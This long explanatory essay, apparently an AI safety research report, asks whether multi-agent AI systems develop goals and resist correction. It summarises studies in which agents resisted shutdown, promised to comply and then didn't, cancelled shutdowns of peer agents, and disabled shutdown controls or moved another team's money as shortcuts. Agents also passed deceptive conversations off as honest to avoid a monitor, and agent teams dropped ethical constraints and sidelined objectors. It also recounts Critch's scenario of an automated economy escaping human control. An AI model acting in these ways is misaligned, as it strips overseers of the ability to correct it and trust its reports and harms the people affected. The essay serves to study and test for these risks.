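The staircase lamp has perfect synergy, but it isn't pursuing anything. Synergy describes how the parts of a system relate to one another. To say that the system has a goal, we must also identify an outcome and predict what the system will do to reach it when circumstances change. Riedl notes that this kind of structure occurs in very simple systems, including models of how things spread through a population, and does not imply sophisticated thought.

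The groups in the guessing game have a goal, but it was assigned to them in the prompts, which all include the sentence "Your goal is to help your group sum to the mystery number." The agents also develop a division of labour that none of them planned, which can help the group reach sums that identical agents would miss. This ability belongs to the group as a whole, like that of the team that wrote a financial report in an earlier example.

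To look for a system-level goal, a researcher could remove that sentence, give each agent a narrower task, and then change the hidden number mid-game. If the group's sum followed the new number even though this didn't help any agent with its own task, the agents' separate aims would not explain the result.

### Organisations that do what a single agent refuses to do

Unlike the guessing game, the tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) conflict with the group members' values. The paper compares AI organisations with single agents running the same model. Each organisation is a team of language models that have different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common goal.

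The twelve tasks set business results against ethical behaviour. In ten, a client asked a consultancy for a proposal, in a situation based on a case that a US federal agency had brought against a company or individual. In the other two, a software team wrote a program, one to recommend news articles and the other to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

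In one consultancy task, a bank wanted 25% more profit from its consumer loans. It mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who paid more in fees and took longer to repay. A single agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 refused to exploit these customers and proposed fairer loans instead. An organisation of agents using the same model recommended looking for customers in areas where households earned less than 45,000 dollars, and preparing documents to defend the plan against regulators. On scales from 1 to 7, the single agent's proposal scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics, while the organisation's scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

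Shen and colleagues used seven language models as graders and averaged their scores. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on the ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received very high ethics scores. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about 22% of the original gap.

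People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals from organisations averaged 0.38 and those from single agents averaged 0.72. The language models' average ratings for the same proposals were 0.42 and 0.85. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters specialised in ethics, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the human ratings make it unlikely that the gap came only from graders rewarding cautious language.

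The structure of an organisation made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and varied their roles, hierarchies and lists of contacts. They also varied how many agents were told to ignore ethics. Consultancies with a larger share of agents without this instruction had higher ethics scores and lower business scores.

### How the constraints disappeared

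A manager who divides a job tells each helper what to do but may not mention what everyone should avoid. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as preparing financial projections or searching the web, contributed without considering them. Some agents objected by email, but others ignored the objections and left the objectors off later emails. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore received input mainly from the agents that were still contributing.

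An organisation of agents could violate a constraint even when the client had written it down. The request for the news program said that misinformation should make up less than 5% of the top 50 articles. In one run, a single agent's program lowered the ranking of articles that looked false, and 20% of its recommendations were misinformation. In the corresponding run by an organisation, one agent wrote documentation that listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more false they looked, so 88% of the recommendations were misinformation.

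Having a reviewer didn't reliably help. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests without checking whether the new work fitted with their own.

These agents were not strictly short-sighted. The consultants, for example, worked over many turns and could see their own earlier work and the messages they had received. Strictly short-sighted components would probably be even more likely to lose a constraint, since they would have no reason to consider anything outside their current task.

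### A new goal or a lost constraint?

These organisations may have pursued the goal the client had given them and lost some of the constraints while doing so. That explanation is simpler than saying they acquired a goal that none of their members had, such as making a profit whatever the consequences.

On average, the organisations became less ethical and more profitable, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have had the opposite effect. This consistent direction could arise without a new goal. The client's request put the business goal first, and each subtask contributed to it, while the ethical constraints often came only from the model's training or from a line that was not passed on. If a team loses whatever its subtasks leave out, it will usually lose the constraints and keep the business goal.

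How the agents treated objectors is better evidence for a new goal. No agent had the job of suppressing objections, but the agents' choices about whom to email kept objections out of the final proposal, which works like selection among contributions. But the organisation might filter out anything that slows it down. A researcher could test this by having one agent object that the plan will lose money. If the others exclude that agent too, they are filtering out objections in general. If they listen to it and exclude only the ethical objector, they are filtering for profit.

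Changing the assigned goal would test this more decisively. Suppose the bank asks for as few customer complaints as possible and doesn't mention profit. An organisation that loses unstated constraints might propose something far too expensive, such as refunding every fee the bank has ever charged, whereas one with its own goal of making a profit would still steer its proposals towards profit. The twelve tasks can't separate these explanations, because they all ask for a better business result.

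If profit kept returning, the researchers could add the ethical constraints to every subtask and make sure every agent read the objections. Ethical behaviour should then recover if the constraints had simply been lost. If the organisation instead found another way to exploit the same customers, the evidence for a system-level goal would be much stronger.

The news program needs a different test, because its ranking code may have contained a mistake. Misinformation attracted more views on average in the data that Shen and colleagues used, so such a mistake would also have helped the business goal. They could instead give the agents data in which accurate articles attract more views on average. A team pursuing views would start to favour accurate articles, while a team that had confused the meaning of a score would probably keep recommending false ones.

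For now, the lost constraint is the better explanation. It accounts for the contradiction between the documentation and the code without assuming that the organisation had a goal the client had not requested.

Results with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, show that the problem isn't inevitable. The table gives the difference between organisations and single agents on scales from 0 to 1. A negative ethics figure means organisations behaved less ethically.

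| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap nearly closed, but the organisations also lost nearly all of their business advantage. In the news task, the newer model made single agents and organisations more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. Better behaviour by individual agents can therefore carry over to a team, but this depends on the task.

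OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between single agents and organisations. Single agents using GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores, which left organisations little room to do worse. Organisations using GPT-5-mini struggled with basic coordination, such as formatting emails correctly. OpenAI also didn't train its models on Claude's constitution. When Shen and colleagues graded the models against OpenAI's own published principles, organisations did worse than single agents in only some scenarios, including the bank loans.

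### Teams that lose track of the task

A team can also drift from its assigned goal. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by an unrelated research group (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared a single agent with six kinds of multi-agent system on 45 computing tasks. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the systems passed work along a chain or through fixed roles, while others had a coordinator or let an agent delegate work to helpers. A language model judged whether each step contributed to the original goal.

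The multi-agent systems went off track two to five times as often as the single agent. Nearly all of their off-track steps repeated something that an agent had already tried, as one would expect from agents that don't know what the others have done. This repetition is no sign of a new goal, because if the systems had been pursuing a different outcome, their off-track steps should have led towards it.

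The agents also had trouble giving one another the right information. Depending on the system, 4% to 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. After taking over a piece of work, agents made up to 2.3 times as many tool errors in their first two steps as they did later.

Shen, Wu and colleagues designed a system to address these problems. Each agent keeps a copy of the original instruction, along with its own goal and the conditions its work must meet. An agent can divide its task further, but it must check the combined result against its original goal. When the researchers removed the parts that track goals, the system did slightly worse in all four test settings, solving two to four fewer tasks out of 51 or 89 in each.

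Teams do better when the work divides easily. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones. Pursuing a distant outcome often requires this kind of planning, so these results give little reason to expect that connecting several agents will make them better at pursuing one.

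Mistakes spread less when work is checked. Kim and colleagues found that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams whose coordinator checked the work before combining it. The loss of a constraint from one subtask could spread through a team in a similar way, but the study measured mistakes in ordinary tasks, not the loss of ethical constraints.

When agents work for different people, they may have no common goal. Paliskara and colleagues tested everyday tasks in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four of their simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The researchers helped agents that shared a budget by appointing a leader and stating clear priorities, which gave the group the common standard it had lacked.

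### What the largest teams add

Anthropic's thousand-agent team shows that a large group can keep to an assigned goal for more than a day. Its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was one-seventh the length of the company's earlier proof, and the agents wrote one-third as much text to produce it. Martin reports that the operators gave the team the list of intermediate statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 results that earlier agents had proved. They put one agent in charge but gave no other guidance on how to organise the work or prove the statements.

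The earlier team had more freedom to choose its intermediate goals. According to Anthropic's technical report on that run, people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem, apart from occasional comments on priorities and words of encouragement. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform the agents used, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents set thousands of goals that no person had written, but each was a step towards the assigned theorem.

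A computer checked every proof these teams wrote, and a proof of the wrong statement would not complete the project. An agent with a narrow task could therefore ignore the rest of the work without changing the project's aim. The consultancies had no similar check to show when a proposal had become unfair to the bank's customers.

Agents can organise themselves quite differently on looser tasks. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were bad, but the way agents worked together varied by model. Agents using older models often edited the same files and then abandoned their conflicting changes. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly because they kept to their own files. Only teams using Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and completed most of their changes. Telling the agents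 to form particular teams or obey a chief executive made little difference.

Agents that think alike can also appear to be following a common plan. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system each kept asking for their own jobs to be accepted. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. The agents acted in unison, but the result was bad for all of them, and their individual tasks explain the behavior without a group goal.

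In another case, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They didn't know about one another at first, and they often came into conflict. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, they eventually agreed to compare how well the three versions performed. The agents whose versions lost accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

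This agreement resembles the contracts between David and John in the pizza example. After making it, the group behaved like one agent that preferred the best-performing version, although no user had asked for that. The group's new standard was not entirely neutral, because the agent working in the programming language Rust had looked for measures that would favour Rust. Like David and John, the agents had to look ahead to reach their agreement, so strictly myopic components could not have made it on their own.

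Agents can develop joint aims that no one assigned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents at OpenAI that should have worked separately but took up shared projects. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the "collective".

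## When would a system with a goal of its own resist correction?

A system can pursue an outcome and still stop as soon as someone tells it to. The sixteen agents that wrote the C compiler worked toward a target for two weeks, but their operator could have ended the project at any time by not starting the next session.

A composite *resists* a correction if it acts in ways that prevent, delay or reverse it. A goal alone doesn't produce such behaviour. Three further conditions have to hold:

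- The correction would reduce the outcome that the composite pursues.
- The composite's actions can affect whether the correction happens or lasts.
- The process that shapes the composite's behaviour registers that effect.

The process might be training, payments between the parts, a file of notes, or reasoning inside one part. Even if all three conditions hold, resistance is likely but not certain, because the process may respond too weakly or never find a way to resist.

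### The three conditions in the shop

Suppose the shop's calls have come to follow the line "Keep the range small" in their shared notes, and the pipeline has passed the adaptation test. The manager now wants to suspend the pipeline occasionally and order by hand.

Whether a suspension threatens the small range depends on what happens while the pipeline is off. If a manager who likes variety did the ordering, the range might grow from forty products to sixty. If the software repeated the last order every evening, the range would stay at forty. If nobody ordered anything, the shelves would empty and the range would shrink. The owner can therefore remove the first condition in the case of suspensions by having the software repeat the last order. This doesn't help when the owner wants to change the pipeline's target, because the purpose of that change is to widen the range.

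The owner could also try to penalise resistance, but the penalty would have to outweigh anything the composite could gain. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale can't express the rule "never disobey a shutdown command", because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer therefore has to rank the stop command above every other aim.

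The second condition depends on how the manager decides when to suspend the pipeline. If a suspension follows any month with more than ten rejected orders, the reviewer can prevent it by rejecting fewer. If suspensions follow a fixed calendar, nothing the pipeline does will change the date. Owners can't always use a calendar, however, because some corrections respond to something the pipeline did. A pipeline that hid the behaviour would avoid the correction. Checking on random dates, using records that the pipeline can't edit, makes the behaviour harder to hide.

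The third condition depends on what gets written in the notes. Each part's score covers only tonight's work, so a suspension next month changes none of the scores. But one call might write, "The manager suspended ordering after twelve rejections, and the range grew," and a later call might shorten this to "Reject fewer orders." The reviewer would then follow that line every evening without looking ahead, and the pipeline would avoid suspensions. The owner can remove the condition by keeping suspensions out of the notes.

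Payments can carry the same information. Suppose the shop's buyers trade the stock position in nightly auctions, as in the earlier example, and a suspension would cost later buyers 200 dollars in lost income. If a rejected order raises the chance of a suspension from 10% to 20%, the position is worth 20 dollars less after a rejection. Tonight's buyer will therefore give up as much as 20 dollars to avoid one. The owner could keep bids from falling by paying later buyers 200 dollars for each suspension. But if the owner paid 300 dollars, later buyers would gain 100 dollars from each suspension, and the buyers would start to provoke rejections.

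Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. As Perez explains, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a system can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them. Designers can make only some learning algorithms safe to interrupt.

### What the power-seeking theorems cover

Some well-known theorems suggest that the first condition will hold for most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies environments with a finite number of states, where a reward function gives each state a number. It examines how shuffling these numbers among the states changes the best policy.

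For example, suppose the shop can settle permanently into one of three states: the pipeline is off, running with a small range, or running with a wide range. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these states. Being off is best in two of them, and running is best in the other four. If there were nine running states instead of two, being off would be best in only a tenth of the possible orders.

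The main theorem concerns policies that achieve the highest average reward over an unlimited future. For any set of rewards, shuffling them makes it optimal to avoid a given final state at least as often as it makes it optimal to end there. Permanent shutdown is a final state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that such policies tend to avoid it.

The proof holds whether one program or several carry out the policy, so it applies to the joint policy of the forecaster, buyer and reviewer, but only if that policy is optimal for some reward over a long period. Nothing guarantees this. In the storeroom vote, each service had consistent preferences, but no utility function fitted the choices they made together.

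How far ahead the joint policy looks also matters. With a discount factor of 0, only the next state counts. The pipeline then chooses between two next states, "off" and "running tomorrow", and shuffling their rewards favours each equally often. A joint policy that looks only one step ahead therefore has no general tendency to avoid shutdown. But a joint policy can look further ahead than its parts, as in the auctions. Perez also describes theorems by Thornley in which greater patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to interfere with its shutdown button.

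Turner and colleagues also prove a version of the result that holds for every discount factor. It applies only if one choice leaves open a matching copy of everything the other leaves open, and few environments are regular enough to meet this condition.

### Can somebody retarget a pipeline of myopic parts?

Real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. It applies to any process that chooses between results according to some setting, such as a reward function. The process is retargetable from result A to result B if some swap in the settings turns every preference for A into a preference for B.

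They prove that with $n$ separate swaps of this kind, at least $n$ times as many shuffled settings favour B as favour A. In the shop example, one can swap the reward for being off with the reward for either running state. That makes two swaps, which matches the count of four orders to two. A process that chose to be off whatever its settings would not be retargetable.

A process also has to be competent enough to respond to its settings. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an older learning algorithm called DQN never finds its way out of the first room. Rewards in other rooms can't influence what it learns, so nobody can retarget it towards those rooms. The third condition for resistance fails in the same way if the effect of avoiding a correction never comes up during training.

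How many settings favour survival also depends on whether they reward actions or final outcomes. Suppose the player in this game has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the settings reward moves, climbing down is best in only a fifth of the shuffled versions, and the player dies in the rest. If they reward where the player ends up, most versions favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more places. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful.

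A pipeline of myopic parts is retargetable over actions. If the owner swaps the scores for ordering steady and erratic products, tonight's orders will change. The swap will also affect next year's product range, but the owner has to work out how, and the parts don't. An owner who could specify only the desired range would have no score to change.

Connections between the parts can make it possible to redirect the whole system toward a different outcome. When Chang and colleagues moved the final reward in their trading system, the system followed it. Similarly, sessions that work from a feature list will build something else if somebody replaces the list.

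Changing a composite's target can affect whether it keeps running only if its actions can affect this and some process registers the difference they make. These are the second and third conditions for resistance, so retargetability between stopping and continuing to run depends on both.

### Objections to predictions from the theorems

"Most" here means most of the shuffled rewards, with each counted equally. Many of the shop's shuffled rewards would be absurd, such as a high reward for having exactly seventeen garden lamps in stock. Owners choose targets deliberately, so the proportion of shuffled rewards that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a real system will avoid it. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but think it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

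As with myopic training, a trained system may pursue something other than its reward. The mismatch between goal and reward may be even greater in a composite system, where each part has its own score and nobody has trained the whole.

The shop example treats being off as a single state with a single reward, but a real shop keeps operating after somebody switches off its pipeline, and the range might stay small. The main theorem also gives no reason to expect resistance to temporary stops, because a ten-day suspension doesn't change the average reward over an unlimited future. The theorems are a good reason to test a composite for resistance, but they don't show how likely it is to resist or which corrections it would resist.

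### Why Kubernetes restarts a part but accepts a new target

Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of computers, resists one kind of correction and accepts another. It runs programs in packages called containers, which it groups into units called Pods. It can restart a container that fails, and if a whole Pod fails, it can create a replacement to maintain the number of copies the operator specified.

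LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that programs called controllers create the replacements. Each controller runs in a loop, checking for changes and moving the system closer to its desired state. The desired state is stored in a record called the spec. GoLinuxCloud's *Desired State vs Actual State in Kubernetes* describes how the controllers compare this record with what is running and correct any differences.

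Suppose an operator has specified three copies of the shop's website, and one of them is faulty. If the operator deletes that copy, a controller detects that only two remain and starts another. But if the operator changes the number in the spec from three to two, the controller removes a copy and does not replace it.

Deleting a copy meets all three conditions because the number of copies falls below the target, the controller can start another, and its loop detects the gap. Editing the spec to lower the target also leaves fewer copies than the old target required, but the controller now reads only the new target. The third condition fails because no process detects that the old target is gone.

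A composite needs three separate trials, which are stopping a part, stopping the whole, and changing the target. A researcher who tried only one could easily misjudge the system. The table shows the expected results for Kubernetes and for two versions of the shop's pipeline.

| System | Stop a part | Stop the whole | Change the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Replaces the part | Stops | Pursues the new target |
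| Pipeline whose range shrinks because of cautious forecasts | Range recovers if the new forecaster is less cautious | Stops | Has no stored target to change |
| Pipeline that follows a note to keep the range small | Other parts keep the range small | Stops, unless its notes have taught it to avoid suspensions | Follows the new note, unless later calls restore the old one |

Operators often want a system to pass work to another part when one part fails. To test whether the system is also protecting an outcome, the shop's owner could replace the forecaster with a less cautious one, as in the earlier test, and separately with an exact copy. Both replacements interrupt the work equally, so if the reviewer becomes stricter only with the less cautious forecaster, the threat to the range explains the stricter reviews better than the interruption does.

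In the second trial, the owner should announce some stops in advance. A sudden stop shows whether the off switch works, but gives the pipeline no chance to avoid it. The owner could announce before some stops that the manager will widen the range during the stop, and before others that the software will repeat the last order. If the pipeline tries to avoid only the first kind, it is probably protecting its range.

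It can be hard to tell whether the whole system has stopped. Perez notes that stopping one part of a system spread across models, tools and cloud services may leave other parts running. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

In the third trial, the owner should keep watching after the composite has accepted its new target. If later calls restore the old line in the notes, the composite has resisted the change. But the range might also return to its old size because the sales log contains mostly steady products. To tell which happened, the owner could repeat the trial with a log that includes good sales of erratic products.

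### Shutdown tests on language-model agents

Researchers have mostly tested language-model agents one at a time. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed 15 models in 142 simulated work scenarios. A simulated person gave each agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. The agent could use simulated tools, so the researchers could compare its statements with its actions.

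In 26.4% of the 6,944 runs, the agent showed what Zhang and colleagues call self-preservation, which could mean anything from protesting before complying to defeating the change completely. Rates by model ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the runs with self-preservation, the intended change never happened. The conversation was often misleading, because in 35% of these runs the agent promised to take the required step and then didn't.

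Some of the experiments varied something close to the first two conditions. In twelve scenarios, agents blocked the change in 24% of runs when it meant permanent deletion and in 12% when it meant a restricted mode. Their opportunity to block the change also mattered. Among runs with self-preservation, 82% ended without the change when agents had to carry it out themselves, compared with fewer than half when it would happen unless they interfered.

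Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether agents would take shortcuts, such as disabling shutdown controls or moving another team's money, to complete their tasks. The ten models took them in only 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). When the researchers blocked the official way to complete the task, the number rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In another comparison, where the rules allowed the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower when the shortcut didn't help with the task.

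These results suggest that agents often take such actions because doing so helps with an assigned task. The results are weaker evidence of a drive to survive. Unclear instructions are another possible explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a follow-up to an earlier shutdown study attributed much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions.

An agent may also doubt that a stop request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave agents a way to check who had sent them. In 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In one set, the failure rate rose when agents couldn't check the sender, from 11.7% to 47.5% for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

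Doubt about whether a request is genuine doesn't explain every case, since some agents confirmed that it was and still continued, saying they wanted to finish their work. Others stopped too readily. When Biyani and colleagues hid a stop request in data that agents read during their tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, while Qwen never did. Verifying requests is a particular problem for teams, whose members receive many of their instructions from one another. An agent that can't check who sent an order may ignore a genuine one passed on by another agent or obey a false one.

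*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) also found that models that are easy to stop are often easy to exploit. The researchers told twelve models either to wait and give up a higher payoff, or to act and accept a lower one. Seven models mostly obeyed both instructions. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 could be stopped but not exploited.

### When one agent keeps another running

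In some scenarios, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent to shut down a related agent, such as its own helper or another copy of the same model. In 70% of the runs where the agent resisted, it acted directly on the shutdown mechanism, for example by cancelling the shutdown. Across all scenarios, agents did this in only 19% of the runs with self-preservation. The 70% figure doesn't measure how often agents protected one another.

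Another agent's presence can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make decisions about their own shutdown, with and without a peer in the scenario, and about the peer's shutdown. The peer's presence raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Protecting the peer appeared as a separate behaviour. Not every model reacted this way, and one of the three patterns Yang describes is full compliance.

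These results show that testing an agent alone can greatly underestimate how much it resists correction when other agents are present. But a single model still made each decision, so the results don't show that several agents were protecting a shared outcome.

An agent may protect another agent to preserve unfinished work. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It showed self-preservation in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory contained a clinic's only copy of some notes. It could have told the human about the notes and then complied. In another test, agents had to choose which services to keep in a cost cut. They protected an ordinary tool in 64% of runs and themselves in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. If agents protect tools this often, protecting another agent is weak evidence of loyalty to it.

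In a further comparison, agents protected other agents no more than they protected humans. The agents labelled conversations that would be used to train a deception detector. They passed off deceptive conversations as honest in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agent doing the labelling, but in only 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

How much a model resists being replaced also depends on how the replacement is described. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models resisted an upgrade that would replace them. It found that resistance rose by 5 percentage points when the prompt called the successor a competitor. When the prompt called it a fine-tuned version of the same model, resistance fell by 8.7 points in one type of model and by 16.5 points in models that reason before answering. A team of AI components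 might therefore accept a replacement for one of its members under one description and resist the same replacement under another.

### How to test a whole team

Suppose ten agents are building a website, and an operator orders the coordinator to shut down the agent that writes the payment code. The coordinator does so but restarts the agent an hour later. It might have done this because it tends to protect other agents, because it doubted the order, or because it was trying to finish the website.

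The researchers could replace the coordinator with a model that reliably shuts down other agents when told to. If the payment agent then stays off, the old coordinator caused the resistance. If other members find new ways to restart it, the resistance comes from more than one part of the team. The researchers could then add another agent that writes the payment code equally well. If the members no longer restart the original payment agent, they were probably protecting the website, which is the team's assigned goal.

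The researchers could look for a system-level goal by changing the assignment, as in the test suggested for the consultancies. They could ask for a printed catalogue instead of a website, make sure every member received the new assignment, and see whether the team kept returning to work on the website even when this lowered every member's score.

The same team might accept a new assignment immediately but keep restarting its members. Or it might shut down completely when told to, but return to the website whenever someone turned it back on. None of the shutdown tests described here ran all three trials on a team.

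## Can a network resist correction without being an agent?

The tests in the previous section check whether a composite protects an outcome. A network can become hard to stop without protecting any outcome, simply because its owners scrap the services that are easy to remove and keep the rest.

Drexler came to a similar view while discussing *instrumental convergence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Drexler points out that these help only with goals that concern the future. For example, surviving after the current sentence is finished does not help a translation program translate that sentence.

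Drexler still expects an economy of such services to move towards all five, because each has a local cause. A self-driving car avoids crashes because avoiding them is part of driving. Software stays in use if people find it valuable. Many separate research projects, each with a limited task, together improve the technology. Services get resources by selling something useful, or by theft and fraud.

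Drexler called these *tropisms* in his 2019 report, borrowing biologists' word for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. In 2023, after the arrival of large language models, he still expected instrumental goals to emerge as "evolutionary, system-level tropisms". Treating them as the will of a superintelligent agent would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem, which may be a useful way to think but doesn't make the ecosystem an agent. Drexler also considers it circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue these goals better, since only an agent would plan to do that.

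Some tropisms make correction easier. For example, security software that protects a program from tampering also lets the program's owner upgrade or replace it safely. The tropism towards survival is the most likely to cause trouble.

### Survival without a plan

Suppose a network contains equal numbers of two variants of a service. In every round, owners withdraw 10% of the first variant and 2% of the second. After 20 rounds, about 12% of the first variant ($0.9^{20}$) and 67% of the second ($0.98^{20}$) remain. About 85% of the surviving services are therefore the variant that owners withdraw less often, even though no component aimed for this result or needed any information about withdrawals.

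If the owners fill each gap with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, the network stays the same size and the expected shares are the same. After 40 rounds, the second variant makes up about 97% of the network.

This may be good news, since the second variant may work better. But suppose the variants are equally good, and owners try to withdraw 10% of each in every round. Attempts to withdraw the first variant always succeed. Four out of five attempts on the second fail, because other services depend on it and the owner has to put it back. The share of all attempts that succeed falls from 60% at the start to 32% after 20 rounds. The network has become much harder to correct, although each variant still behaves exactly as it did at the start.

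In the previous section, resistance required a process that responds to the effect of a correction. Here that process is selection, which works even though the network isn't pursuing an outcome that the correction would interfere with.

The size of the difference matters a lot. If owners withdrew 2.1% of the first variant instead of 10%, the second would make up only 50.5% of the survivors after 20 rounds. Selection of this kind is also more a prospect than an established fact about AI. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the main selection pressure on today's most powerful systems still comes from training, but pressure from developers and users who replace deployed agents could become more relevant.

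*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar process with both human and AI populations. AI systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, whether or not they intend to reproduce. Helping humans slows a system's reproduction, but it strengthens the people who can restore AI systems after a shock. This gives helpful systems an advantage if people restore them in particular. The advantage shrinks if people also restore systems that never helped, or if AI systems can recover without people.

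### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which a whole economy becomes impossible to correct. It begins when technology companies sell software that studies a firm's finances, work and staff relations to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

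The most automated firms make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. They include mines, builders, power companies and factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. One firm in the web adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrading itself. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

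At first people are delighted, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The low prices also make it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Production eventually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

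Critch retells the story in versions that have different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments can't without a civil war.

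Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it tends to continue when someone disturbs it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

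In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If one company slows down to consult its human staff, its customers move to a faster one. So replacing that company's software or closing the company changes little. Critch advises against calling such processes agents, because the label would cause more confusion than it is worth, and adds that some of them are good for society.

The three versions illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it, since Critch wrote all the endings. One reader who admired the essay objected that it assumes firms always adopt the most efficient method. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation.

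### Would loyal AI systems prevent it?

In the comments on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders do so badly. If every company's AI system serves its owners well, the companies will still automate, trade and produce as efficiently as they can, but the proceeds will go to people who want to stay alive. If oxygen or food runs short, these systems should work as hard to secure it as they do to build factories. A loyal AI chief executive would also warn the board where things were heading. Christiano concluded that the story requires AI systems that fail their owners, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

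Critch replied with an account of how a company could drift. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. Even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch sees this as a failure to bargain, and mentions competition law as one reason the boards may be unable to agree.

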